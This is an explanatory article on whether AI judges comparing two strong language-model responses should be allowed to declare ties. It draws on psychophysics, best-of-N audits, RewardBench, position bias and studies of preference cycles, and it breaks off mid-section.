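# Ties and indifference judgments when AI judges compare strong responses

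## Comparing two responses, and what a tie verdict can mean

An AI judge is a language model that assesses the responses of other language models. Developers and researchers use AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because most open-ended requests have no answer key. Judges often compare two responses to decide which is better. A tie is the verdict that neither is. Researchers disagree about whether judges should be allowed to declare ties and what a tie means.

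A user asks two models to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and show their working. Response A pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, notes that each pair adds up to 101, and multiplies by 50 to get 5,050. Response B does the same but also explains that there are 50 pairs because 100 numbers are grouped in twos. Both responses are correct. B's explanation is slightly better, though a reader in a hurry might not notice the difference.

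### How the judge works

The evaluator gives the judge model the whole task in a text prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) includes a typical one. It starts with instructions to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. The user's question comes next, then the two responses, with markers showing where each starts and ends. The judge writes an explanation and then gives its verdict as a letter, with A or B for the better response and C for a tie. Some evaluators also supply a reference answer or a list of criteria.

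In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Some versions don't allow ties. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), for example, defines the judge's output as one of the two responses, which makes the comparison a forced choice.

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one response at a time, say from 1 to 10. Responses A and B might each get a 9 in separate calls, and the scores would not reflect B's extra line. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper on AI judges, describes the trade-off between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. Scoring needs only one call per response, while the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. But a judge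 that scores responses in isolation may miss subtle differences between them.

That loss can be large. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), pointwise scoring left 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied, while pairwise comparison left only 3.9% of the same pairs tied. Coarse scoring explains much of the pointwise tie rate, since the judge used only about twenty different values.

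Fewer ties need not mean better judgments, though. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 questions, each with two strong responses, and had them judge every pair fifty times and score every response fifty times. The scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, yet the same judges often picked a winner when asked which response was better. Yagubyan suspects that forcing a choice can turn a weak or nonexistent preference into a verdict, but the direct comparison may instead have brought out differences that the scores were too coarse to show.

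### What people do with the verdicts

The most visible use of pairwise verdicts is ranking models. An evaluator collects verdicts over many questions, often comparing every model with one fixed opponent, and ranks the models from the results. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) has the judge answer on a five-step scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means equal. It then estimates each model's strength using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns the gap between two quality scores into a probability of winning.

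A second use is choosing the best of several responses. A developer has a model write, say, four responses to the same question and keeps the one the judge rates highest. With the coarse scores in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, at least two responses tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the score alone couldn't determine which one to keep.

The third is training. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the main applications of pairwise judging. The judge's preferences replace people's, and the new model learns from them. Developers often put a reward model between the judge and the new model, which learns from preferences to give a response a numerical score. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, a reward model scores each response separately, and the higher score wins. If a judge prefers response B in the example, the new model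 learns to write a little more like B, whatever the reason for the verdict.

### Four states behind one verdict

Suppose the judge returns a tie on the two sums. At least four different states of affairs could lie behind it.

The responses may be equal, depending on the criterion. Both arrive at 5,050 by a sound method, so they are equally correct, but they are not equally clear. The criterion also made a large difference in the human ratings that Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected for *PRIMEAPE*, which cover 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators called 94.6% of the pairs ties on safety, but for the same pairs the figure was 72.4% on truthfulness and 13.8% on overall quality.

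Whether two responses tie also depends on how small a difference the evaluator counts. For one part of the study, Mikhailov and colleagues had people read the judges' written reasons and identify the preference in them. Under their guidelines, "Both are fine, but B is slightly clearer" is a preference for B, not a tie. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, treat some small differences as ties. They compare correct mathematical proofs of the same problem and measure how far a strong model can shorten each proof without changing its argument. If the results for two proofs differ by no more than 10%, they count the proofs as equally concise, because they did not want harmless variation in wording to decide a comparison.

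A tie can also mean that both responses are good enough for the purpose. Someone checking a total on a worksheet can use A or B equally well. The judge may have noticed that the explanations differ, but the difference doesn't matter to this user.

A tie can also mean that both responses are bad. Suppose the user had asked for a formula that works for any last number, not just 100. Neither response gives one, even with B's extra line. Many procedures record this case and the previous one under the same label. In one test by Petrov and colleagues, two models try to solve a problem with a particular technique, and a model wins only if it succeeds and the other fails. Two successes and two failures are both recorded as ties.

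Finally, the judge may be unable to tell which response is better. It may have no way to check B's extra line, or no rule for weighing A's brevity against B's fuller account. The responses may still differ in quality when a judge declares a tie for this reason. In statistics, *Weighting by Tying* (2023) separates ranked items that tie because they are equal from those that tie because nobody has enough information to order them. The guidelines in *PRIMEAPE* make the same distinction. A written reason that reaches no conclusion, such as "A is more detailed; B is more concise", goes under "Can't tell" rather than "Tie".

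People decline to choose for a similar mix of reasons. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) collects several from psychology and philosophy: the difference is too small to perceive, neither option is good enough, both are attractive, or each has good and bad points. A language model's ties may not have the same causes, but a verdict of C is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't show why the judge chose it.

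### Why strong responses make the matter pressing

When one response in a pair was usually much worse than the other, evaluators could mostly ignore these issues. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with human raters, excluding ties, rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Near-equal pairs, which differ very little or not at all in quality, were already the hard cases.

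Ties are also becoming more common. In machine translation, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) observed in *Ties Matter* that better systems produce more translations in which expert raters find no errors, and these all get the same score. Up to 53% of the pairs in their data were already tied, and they expect the number to grow as quality improves. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports tie rates (the share of comparisons that end in a tie) for human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The median was 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, but 21.1% where the two models were closely matched. This is evidence about closeness rather than strength, since two equally poor chatbots would presumably tie often too.

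Two correct responses can still differ in useful ways, so a judge that treats all correct answers as equal can lose information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) considers tests on which strong models all answer correctly, so their scores no longer separate them. The researchers gave AI judges only the records of correctly solved problems and used the judges' verdicts to predict how well each model would do on harder ones. Comparing records in pairs cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from test scores alone, while scoring each record separately brought no significant gain. The advantage of pairwise comparison was not dependable, and in maths and science it disappeared in four of the ten periods examined.

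A judge may also call a tie because it is less capable at the task than the models whose responses it compares. For example, two responses to an olympiad problem may reach the same answer in the same confident style, but with a gap in the middle of one argument. A judge that can't follow that argument may wrongly call a tie.

Some evidence suggests that judges do fail in this way. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models judge less accurately on queries where they could not improve a faulty response themselves. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. The models' unfamiliar style may explain this as much as the judges' lack of skill. A judge that can solve a problem may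 also still misjudge an answer to it. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials, including on some problems it could solve when asked separately. When it first wrote its own solution and used that as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

Evaluators cannot always avoid the problem by using a stronger judge, because none exists for the strongest models. Some researchers therefore deliberately study weaker judges, hoping that weak supervision can still guide a more capable system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is one example.

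Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second, matters a great deal when responses are close. The usual check is to swap the two responses and ask again. If the judge picks whichever response comes first both times, its verdict depends on position rather than content. Across the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, 15.0% of decisions favoured the first position in both orders and 4.2% favoured the second. On average, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, but the figure was 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31.1% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The bias is strongest when the gap in quality is small, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). So for a pair like the two sums, the order of presentation could easily affect the verdict more than B's extra line.

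The other property is resolution, a judging procedure's ability to detect small but real differences in quality. A kitchen scale that reads in ten-gram steps can show the same weight for two letters that differ by two grams, even when it works properly. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested resolution with a hundred pairs in which both responses give the same correct answer but one weakens or leaves out a step of the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete response in 91 pairs. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete response in 71.5% of comparisons and called a tie in the other 28.5%. Yet the commercial judges in the study picked a correct response over a plainly wrong one at least 93% of the time. Softer prompts produced fewer ties on the same close pairs, so resolution depends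 on the instructions as well as the model.

### Four views of what the judge should do

Designers of judging procedures have handled ties in four ways. Some use forced choice, which requires the judge to name a winner every time, however close the responses are. Others let the judge declare a tie. A third group has the evaluator infer ties from close scores or from verdicts that change when the judge repeats the comparison. A fourth would replace "tie" with more specific verdicts, such as "both acceptable", "both bad" and "cannot tell".

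## The case for making the judge pick a winner

The argument for forced choice requires only that the judge be right more often than a coin toss, not that it be sure which response is better. A verdict that is right 55% of the time is weak evidence, but recording a tie discards that evidence.

Suppose model X writes slightly better responses than model Y, and a judge compares them on 1,000 questions. If the judge calls a tie every time, the evaluator learns nothing about which model is better. Suppose instead that the judge has to choose, and it picks X's response 550 times. If the models were equally good, X would get at least that many wins in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons, provided the judge's errors on different questions are independent.

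### What people can tell when they think they are guessing

Nineteenth-century psychologists had a similar dispute about human perception. Many believed in a least perceptible difference, a threshold below which no effort of attention could detect a difference. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow pointed out that this belief could be tested. If it were true, people who had to choose between two sensations that differed by less than the threshold would be wrong as often as they were right.

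The two men tested this on themselves. A kilogram on a modified post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip. The operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or started with that weight in place, removed it and put it back. The order for each trial was set by a shuffled pack of cards. The subject had to say which order had been used and could not decline to answer. He also rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that he had no preference and "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

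| Subject and extra weights | Answers at zero confidence | Share of all answers | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15 to 60 g | 706 | 63% | 62% |
| Jastrow, 15 to 60 g | 1,123 | 57% | 70% |
| Jastrow, 5 to 20 g | 1,560 | 93% | 67% |

Most of these answers would presumably have been ties if the subjects had been allowed to call one. About two-thirds of them were right. Peirce and Jastrow concluded that there was no threshold and that, with enough trials, even the slightest real difference would show up in the majority of answers.

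Their conclusion depends on two conditions that matter for AI judges. The two pressures always differed, so every trial had a right answer. They also set aside what they called constant errors, which averaging can't remove because they push every answer the same way. Position bias is a constant error. If X's response always comes first and the judge favours the first position, more comparisons will only make a wrong conclusion look more certain. The evaluator has to balance the order of the responses as well as collect more verdicts.

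### How caution changes the tie rate

Psychologists now call this kind of test two-alternative forced choice. It is appealing partly because people differ in how readily they admit to being unsure, and a researcher measuring their eyesight or hearing doesn't want to measure their caution as well.

A simple model shows how the two get mixed up. Each time an observer compares two stimuli, the difference that he or she perceives varies randomly around the true difference. *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, a paper on how people judge durations, assumes that observers answer "I can't tell" whenever the perceived difference falls between two limits. If the true difference is *d*, the random variation has standard deviation *σ*, and the limits are −*c* and +*c*, the probability of that answer is

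$$P(\text{tie}) = \Phi\left(\frac{c-d}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-c-d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tie rate depends on *d* and *σ*, which describe what the observer can detect, but also on *c*, which is only a matter of how much evidence the observer wants before choosing.

Tie rates can make two equally able judges look very different. When two judges with the same *σ* compare responses that differ by half of *σ*, a bold judge with limits at a quarter of *σ* calls a tie 17% of the time, and a cautious judge with limits at a full *σ* does so 62% of the time. If both have to choose, and neither favours a position, both are right 69% of the time.

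Ties in this model are also poor evidence that two responses are equal. If the true difference falls to zero, the bold judge's tie rate rises only from 17% to 20%, and the cautious judge's from 62% to 68%.

Nobody has shown that a language model's verdicts follow this formula, but a model's tie rate does depend on more than the differences it can detect. Zhao and colleagues, as described above, got fewer ties on the same close pairs by softening the prompt. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four models declared ties in nearly a third of comparisons between the best passages and unacceptable ones, although they rarely preferred the worse passage.

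Judges with the same tie rate can differ greatly in ability, so the tie rate alone does not show how well a judge can tell responses apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a March 2026 audit of AI judges, includes a test of five models on 500 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B both tied about 60% of pairs, by giving equal scores rather than by declaring a tie. On the pairs they scored differently, Claude agreed with the reference labels 77.7% of the time and Llama 60.4%.

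García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, object that forced choice makes undecided observers guess, and that their guesses may favour one position. The researcher then can't separate what the observers perceived from how they guessed. The paper proposes a third response for indecision. Forced choice therefore removes one kind of bias but leaves room for another. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* similarly contrasts forced choices, which can show position bias, with judgments of one item at a time, which depend on where the observer sets the threshold.

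This objection is weaker if undecided people are not actually guessing. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared two explanations of 19 sets of biased choices. The first is that observers ignore the evidence and guess when it falls within a zone of uncertainty, and the second is that they always follow the evidence but with a shifted cut-off. The second explanation fitted better in 18 of the 19 sets, and in all 19 when the researchers used a simpler version of the guessing model. This favours forced choice because it suggests that even hesitant answers reflect what the observer perceived. The answers are still biased, though, because a shifted cut-off favours one side.

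### When something has to be chosen anyway

A chatbot that drafts four responses can send only one. Landesberg's March 2026 audit gives the example of four drafts whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge rates them all equal, the software has to pick one some other way. A random pick has an expected quality of about 0.74 and misses the best draft three times out of four. When only one draft can be sent, a tie leaves the choice to a rule that ignores what the drafts say, even though the judge has read them.

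When a developer would break a tie at random, a judge that picks a winner will do better if it is right even slightly more than half the time. A tie is useful if the drafts really are about equal and the developer has a good rule to fall back on, such as sending the shortest draft.

Training often needs a winner too. According to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), people may record a win, a loss or a tie, or mark how strong their preference is, but reward model developers usually then convert the data into a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The usual training formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, so it does not allow for a pair without a winner.

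### Benchmarks that allow only one right answer

RewardBench tests reward models with forced choices. Each item has a prompt and two responses, one of which people have verified as better. The reward model scores both and gets the item right only if the better response scores higher. An exact tie therefore counts as a failure, and random scoring gets 50%.

Lambert and colleagues justify requiring a winner by how they chose the pairs. When one response is better for a factual or clear qualitative reason, such as typos in the other response, they expect a good reward model to choose it every time. Many of the coding items pair correct code with code that has a bug. The easiest chat items, from the popular automatic chat test AlpacaEval, pair responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. Lambert and colleagues also had a reason to avoid ordinary preference data, because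 human annotators disagree with each other, which limits accuracy on earlier test sets to between 60% and 70%.

This is a good reason to force a choice on those pairs, but not on near-equal ones. Lambert and colleagues avoided the difficulty by selecting pairs with a known winner. In everyday use, a judge may have to compare two strong responses without one.

Most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark's successor, is still a forced choice, now with one correct response among four, so guessing gets 25%. The exception is a subset called Ties, in which each prompt has several valid answers. A reward model has to score every valid answer above every invalid one, and it also earns credit if the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. The stated aim is to keep training from pushing a model towards one correct answer at the expense of the others.

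### What the best-of-N audit found

The strongest evidence that AI judges can detect differences between responses they rate as tied comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* ("best-of-N" means choosing the best of several responses). Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four ordinary responses and a deliberately bad one as a control. Two of the ordinary responses came from the same Llama-3.3-70B set-up, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored the responses from 0 to 100.

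Every response also had a reference score between 0 and 1, which Landesberg calls the oracle. He measures the judge by its recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

All three terms are averages of the reference scores. If random picks average 0.74, the judge's picks 0.78 and the best possible picks 0.90, the judge has gained 0.04 of a possible 0.16, so recovery is 25%. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one.

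GPT-5's scores recovered only 21.0% in the main test and identified the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random pick. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between its scores and the reference was 0.27. The correlation across all prompts was 0.47, but this overstates how well the scores separate competing responses, because much of it came from agreement about which prompts had good responses overall.

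Landesberg then had GPT-5 directly compare the two responses in each of 7,000 pairs. This cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures are somewhat flattering, because 500 of the pairs included the deliberately bad response and were very easy. But both methods were tested on the same pairs, so the comparison between them is fair.

GPT-5 gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one. When it compared these responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose scores were far apart. As with Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence answers, a reported lack of difference left out a good deal of information.

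On 100 of the small-gap pairs, a judge with this accuracy would choose the better response about 66 times and the worse one about 34 times. Breaking the ties at random would choose the better response about 50 times, or 16 fewer. Because the responses are close in quality, each choice matters little, whether it is right or wrong.

How much these figures mean depends on the reference, which the audit describes only as stored labels from an earlier evaluation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to use the same data, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of responses. Its reference scores came from GPT-5, which rated each response from 0 to 100. If the audit used those scores, the 78.5% shows how often GPT-5's comparisons agree with GPT-5's own scores, and people might have preferred other responses. The reference scores tied on only 16.1% of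 pairs in the main test, far fewer than the judge's scores did, so the two sets must have come from different instructions or settings even if the same model produced both.

The experiment also didn't test forced choice, because the pairwise prompt told GPT-5 that it must always choose but allowed a tie if the responses were "truly indistinguishable". The results show the drawback of coarse scores, and perhaps the benefit of discouraging ties, but not that banning ties would help. A ban could have changed very little, since GPT-5 tied only about 273 of the 7,000 pairs. Even if it had matched its small-gap accuracy on all of them, it would have gained about 45 correct choices over random tie-breaking, or 0.6% of all pairs.

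Nor did direct comparison always beat scoring. Landesberg ran several tests with four responses per prompt:

| Test in the audit | Size | Recovery from scores | Recovery from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four responses, some pairs compared, GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Four responses, all pairs compared, GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
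| Four responses, all pairs compared, GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

When the judge compared all six possible pairs, recovery was lower than with scores, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process). These tests are small, and the result seems to depend heavily on the set-up, since GPT-5's scores recovered almost 80% in one of them but about 21% in the larger tests. Still, the small tests don't support the idea that more verdicts always lead to better choices.

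Breaking ties can also do little by itself to improve accuracy. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each response instead of using one. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the new winners were apparently no better than random picks would have been.

### When the responses really are equal

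All of this evidence comes from pairs in which one choice was correct. Peirce and Jastrow always used different weights, RewardBench includes only pairs with a verified winner, and the 78.5% figure excludes every pair on which the reference was tied. The judge's advantage over a coin toss shrinks as two responses get closer in quality, and it disappears when they are equal because neither choice is then correct.

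Suppose half of the 100 small-gap pairs were exactly equal. On the other 50, the judge would be right about 33 times, against 25 by chance, so the gain would fall from 16 correct choices to 8. The judge would also pick a winner for each of the 50 equal pairs, and the record wouldn't show which pairs those are. If the judge favours the first position or a certain style, its choices on these pairs may reflect that bias, and they may change when someone repeats the comparison.

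Supporters of forced choice can reply that the judge could report its confidence with its choice, as Peirce and Jastrow did, or that the evaluator could estimate the strength of the preference from the probabilities the model gives to each answer. Either method would record a weak preference as weak, but only if the judge's confidence falls when the responses are equally good.

The objection also matters less when a chatbot is choosing between two equally good drafts, because sending either one does no harm. In a leaderboard or training data, though, an arbitrary winner counts as much as a deserved one. A judge that always prefers the longer of two equal responses would raise the rank of wordy models and teach new ones to write longer responses.

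## The case for letting the judge declare a tie

The strongest argument for allowing ties applies when two responses are equally good. If the judge has to pick a winner, its choice reflects only chance or bias, but the result looks like evidence that one response is better.

Suppose models X and Y write equally good responses to 1,000 questions. A judge that picks winners at random will give X between 469 and 531 wins about 95% of the time. The rest of the time, one model will lead by more than 62 wins. A biased judge can produce a much bigger lead, and adding questions won't remove it. If the judge calls a tie on every question, neither model gets a lead.

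Allowing ties also preserves information that a count of wins loses. If X and Y each win 500 forced comparisons, their responses may have been equally good every time, or each model may have been much better on half the questions. Verdicts that include ties can distinguish these cases. A developer can use the cheaper model in the first case, but would benefit from sending different questions to different models in the second.

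This argument works in practice only if judges pick winners arbitrarily on near-equal pairs when they don't call ties, and if they use a tie verdict when they have one.

### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, the study described above, provides evidence of arbitrary verdicts. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged the same 29 pairs of responses fifty times. Yagubyan took the questions from ten kinds of task, including writing, coding and ethics, and randomised the order of the responses. GPT-4o-mini wrote one response to each question and GPT-4o wrote the other.

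The flip rate is the share of the fifty verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge picks A 40 times, B eight times and declares two ties, the flip rate is 20%.

| Result over 29 questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between the two responses' scores (10-point scale) | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
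| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 | 8 |

About one verdict in seven went against the judge's usual verdict. The rate of these flips averaged 23.6% on 15 of the 29 questions and 2.9% on the other 14.

Some of the pairs probably did differ, at least by the judge's own scores, although the score gaps were not statistically significant. That result seems to support Yagubyan's suspicion that many of the winners reflected little or no preference, but the significance test compared the two sets of responses across all the questions. If GPT-4o did better on half of them and GPT-4o-mini on the rest, the differences would cancel out. On a single question, fifty scores per response can reveal quite a small gap. Repeated scores for the same response typically varied by about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of fifty has a standard error of about 0.12, a third of GPT-4.1-mini's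 mean gap of 0.36.

A stable verdict isn't necessarily sound. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred response A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan attributes this to position bias, but also points out that GPT-4o-mini wrote the A responses and may have favoured its own work. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, cut the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%, but an arbitrary verdict is still arbitrary when the judge repeats it more often. Majority voting has the same limit. A majority of 11 runs matched the fifty-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but the evaluator only learns which response the judge usually picks.

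Yagubyan describes the comparisons as forced choices, but both versions of the prompt let the judge answer "A, B, or tie". A tie was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three questions and GPT-4o-mini's on none. The experiment therefore supports the claim that judges give unstable verdicts on close pairs, but it gives weaker support for offering a tie option, because judges may keep naming winners even when a tie is allowed.

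### Two paraphrases by the same model

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) used deliberately similar pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, with the same meaning and only superficial differences in wording. Five small open models then judged 1,000 pairs under three prompting schemes.

In the baseline scheme, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, called structured chain-of-thought, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted the passages that supported them. In a separate stage, it used these notes, which it could no longer change, to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the combined scores determined the verdict.

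| Judge | Ties, baseline | Ties, structured chain-of-thought | Ties, Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 84.0% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 72.8% | 88.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 0% | 73.5% | 89.7% |

These ties were correct only if the summaries were equal, and nobody had established that for every pair. Two annotators checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. A tie was therefore probably the right verdict on most pairs, though not all.

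Forcing a judge to pick a winner can be misleading. In the baseline, Mistral-7B's verdicts split 550 to 450 between two sets of paraphrases by the same model. That split would normally be strong evidence that one model writes better than another. Here, the lead came from chance or bias, unless one set of paraphrases happened to be slightly better.

Irrelevant labels had a far larger effect. Tapwal and colleagues told the judges that the first summary came from a language model and the second from older software that extracts sentences, although the same model had written both. Under the baseline scheme, Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr then chose the first summary all 1,000 times. When the labels were swapped, Mistral and Zephyr still chose the first summary every time, and Gemma chose it 800 times. It is therefore unclear what about the labels influenced the judges, but the summaries had not changed.

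It is also unclear why the baseline judges never called a tie. Tapwal and colleagues say the baseline scheme didn't allow it, yet "Tie" is one of the three verdicts in the prompt they print. If the judges received that prompt, they never chose "Tie" in 5,000 judgments and used it only when they had to work through the criteria. If their prompt left out the option, they couldn't call a tie, and the experiment can't separate the effect of allowing ties from the effect of asking for more careful reasoning.

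The more serious gap is that Tapwal and colleagues do not report how often the two structured schemes produce ties on clearly unequal pairs. A judge that called everything a tie would have done even better on this test. Proof-Before-Preference may also produce ties simply because it gives whole-number scores on a short scale, so two similar summaries can easily get the same total. Coarse scores tied many unequal pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, and they could do so here.

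### Sitting out a vote

A tie verdict is also useful when several judges vote, because a judge with no preference can abstain. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use tie verdicts in a method for choosing the best of several solutions to a problem. The solutions compete in a knockout tournament, usually with eight entrants. Five AI judges vote on each match, each considering one aspect, such as logic, factual accuracy or the handling of units. A judge can prefer either solution or answer "no preference" if both are "equally good or equally flawed".

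Guan and Du give two reasons for letting the judge declare a tie. Both solutions may be right or both wrong, in which case a forced choice would add noise to the tournament. Forcing a choice might also use more tokens, since the judge could spend longer looking for a difference. In one of their examples, five judges compare two answers to a counting problem about numbers in a circle. Four prefer the correct answer, while the fifth, which checks units, finds no relevant difference and abstains.

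Letting judges abstain can change which solution wins. Suppose two judges prefer solution B, one prefers A, and two have no preference. B wins by two votes to one. If the undecided judges had to vote and chose at random, both would pick A a quarter of the time and B would lose. The case for allowing ties is weaker if the undecided judges would be right more often than not, because their votes could then sometimes overturn a wrong majority. But a simple vote count would give their votes as much weight as those of confident judges.

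The tournament still has to produce a winner, so if the votes are tied or every judge abstains, the software picks a solution at random. It also asks each judge twice, once with the solutions in each order, and assigns that judge's vote at random if the two answers disagree. These random votes bring back some of the noise that the "no preference" option is meant to keep out, and the software could have counted the disagreements as abstentions instead.

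The method did better than three alternatives in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. Guan and Du tested the effects of comparing solutions in pairs and of dividing the judgment into aspects, but they did not compare the tournament with and without the "no preference" option, so the results don't show that abstentions helped.

### Cycles among close responses

If forced verdicts on close responses are partly arbitrary, they should sometimes contradict each other. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking can satisfy. If a judge chose at random in each comparison between three equal responses, this would happen a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts form a cycle.

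*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether contradictions become more common as models get closer in ability. GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from groups of three models on AlpacaEval questions. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 3.98% of questions when the models were far apart in ability and 8.45% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of questions however close the models were.

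Many of these inconsistencies involved ties, such as A beating B while C tied with both, rather than cycles. Xu and colleagues treated a preference as a tie when the judge's probability of choosing one response, averaged over both orders, was between 47.5% and 52.5%. Without this tie band, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 0.25% of questions for the widely spaced models and 2.86% for the close ones. So cycles do seem to be more common among close models, but they are still far rarer than random choice would produce.

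The remaining verdicts could still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the longest response will never produce a cycle among responses of different lengths. Even without the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo had inconsistencies on no more than 2% of questions, though it changed its preference with the order of the responses far more often than GPT-4-Turbo did. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for length, kept its verdicts consistent.

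Other studies also found cycles but did not sort them by how close the responses were. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), on long answers to questions, the cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) examines many responses by a single model, which are likely to include close ones. The judges' preferences often contained a cycle when the group was large enough, though larger groups also offer more chances for one. Judging each checklist item separately reduced cycles but did not eliminate them. In the tournaments, by contrast, Guan and Du found consistent preferences in 89% to 98% of groups of three solutions, depending on the judge.

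Allowing ties may create new contradictions. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found that most inconsistencies in its tests involved ties. The judge would call A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. The baseline method compared each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts differed, so some of these ties reflected an unstable judge. Using the model's probabilities to settle uncertain cases reduced inconsistencies from 15.22% to 4.40% for Llama-3.1-70B.

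Two ties and one win among three responses are contradictory only if a tie means exact equality. Suppose the responses deserve 70, 73 and 76 points, and a judge can detect only differences of five points or more. It will correctly prefer the third to the first and report no visible difference in the other two pairs. But if a judge prefers the second to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third, at least one verdict must be wrong if the responses can be ranked at all.

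### Whether a tie option invites evasion

The main objection to allowing ties is that a judge may declare them instead of looking for subtle differences. Xu and colleagues suggest this may have happened when they gave GPT-4-Turbo a tie option for comparing three close models. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Without the option, there were 301 questions on which its preferences in all three comparisons survived a change of order. With the option, there were 210. The effect on contradictions was less clear, as they rose from 47 to 92 when counted without a tie band but fell from 153 to 144 when counted with one.

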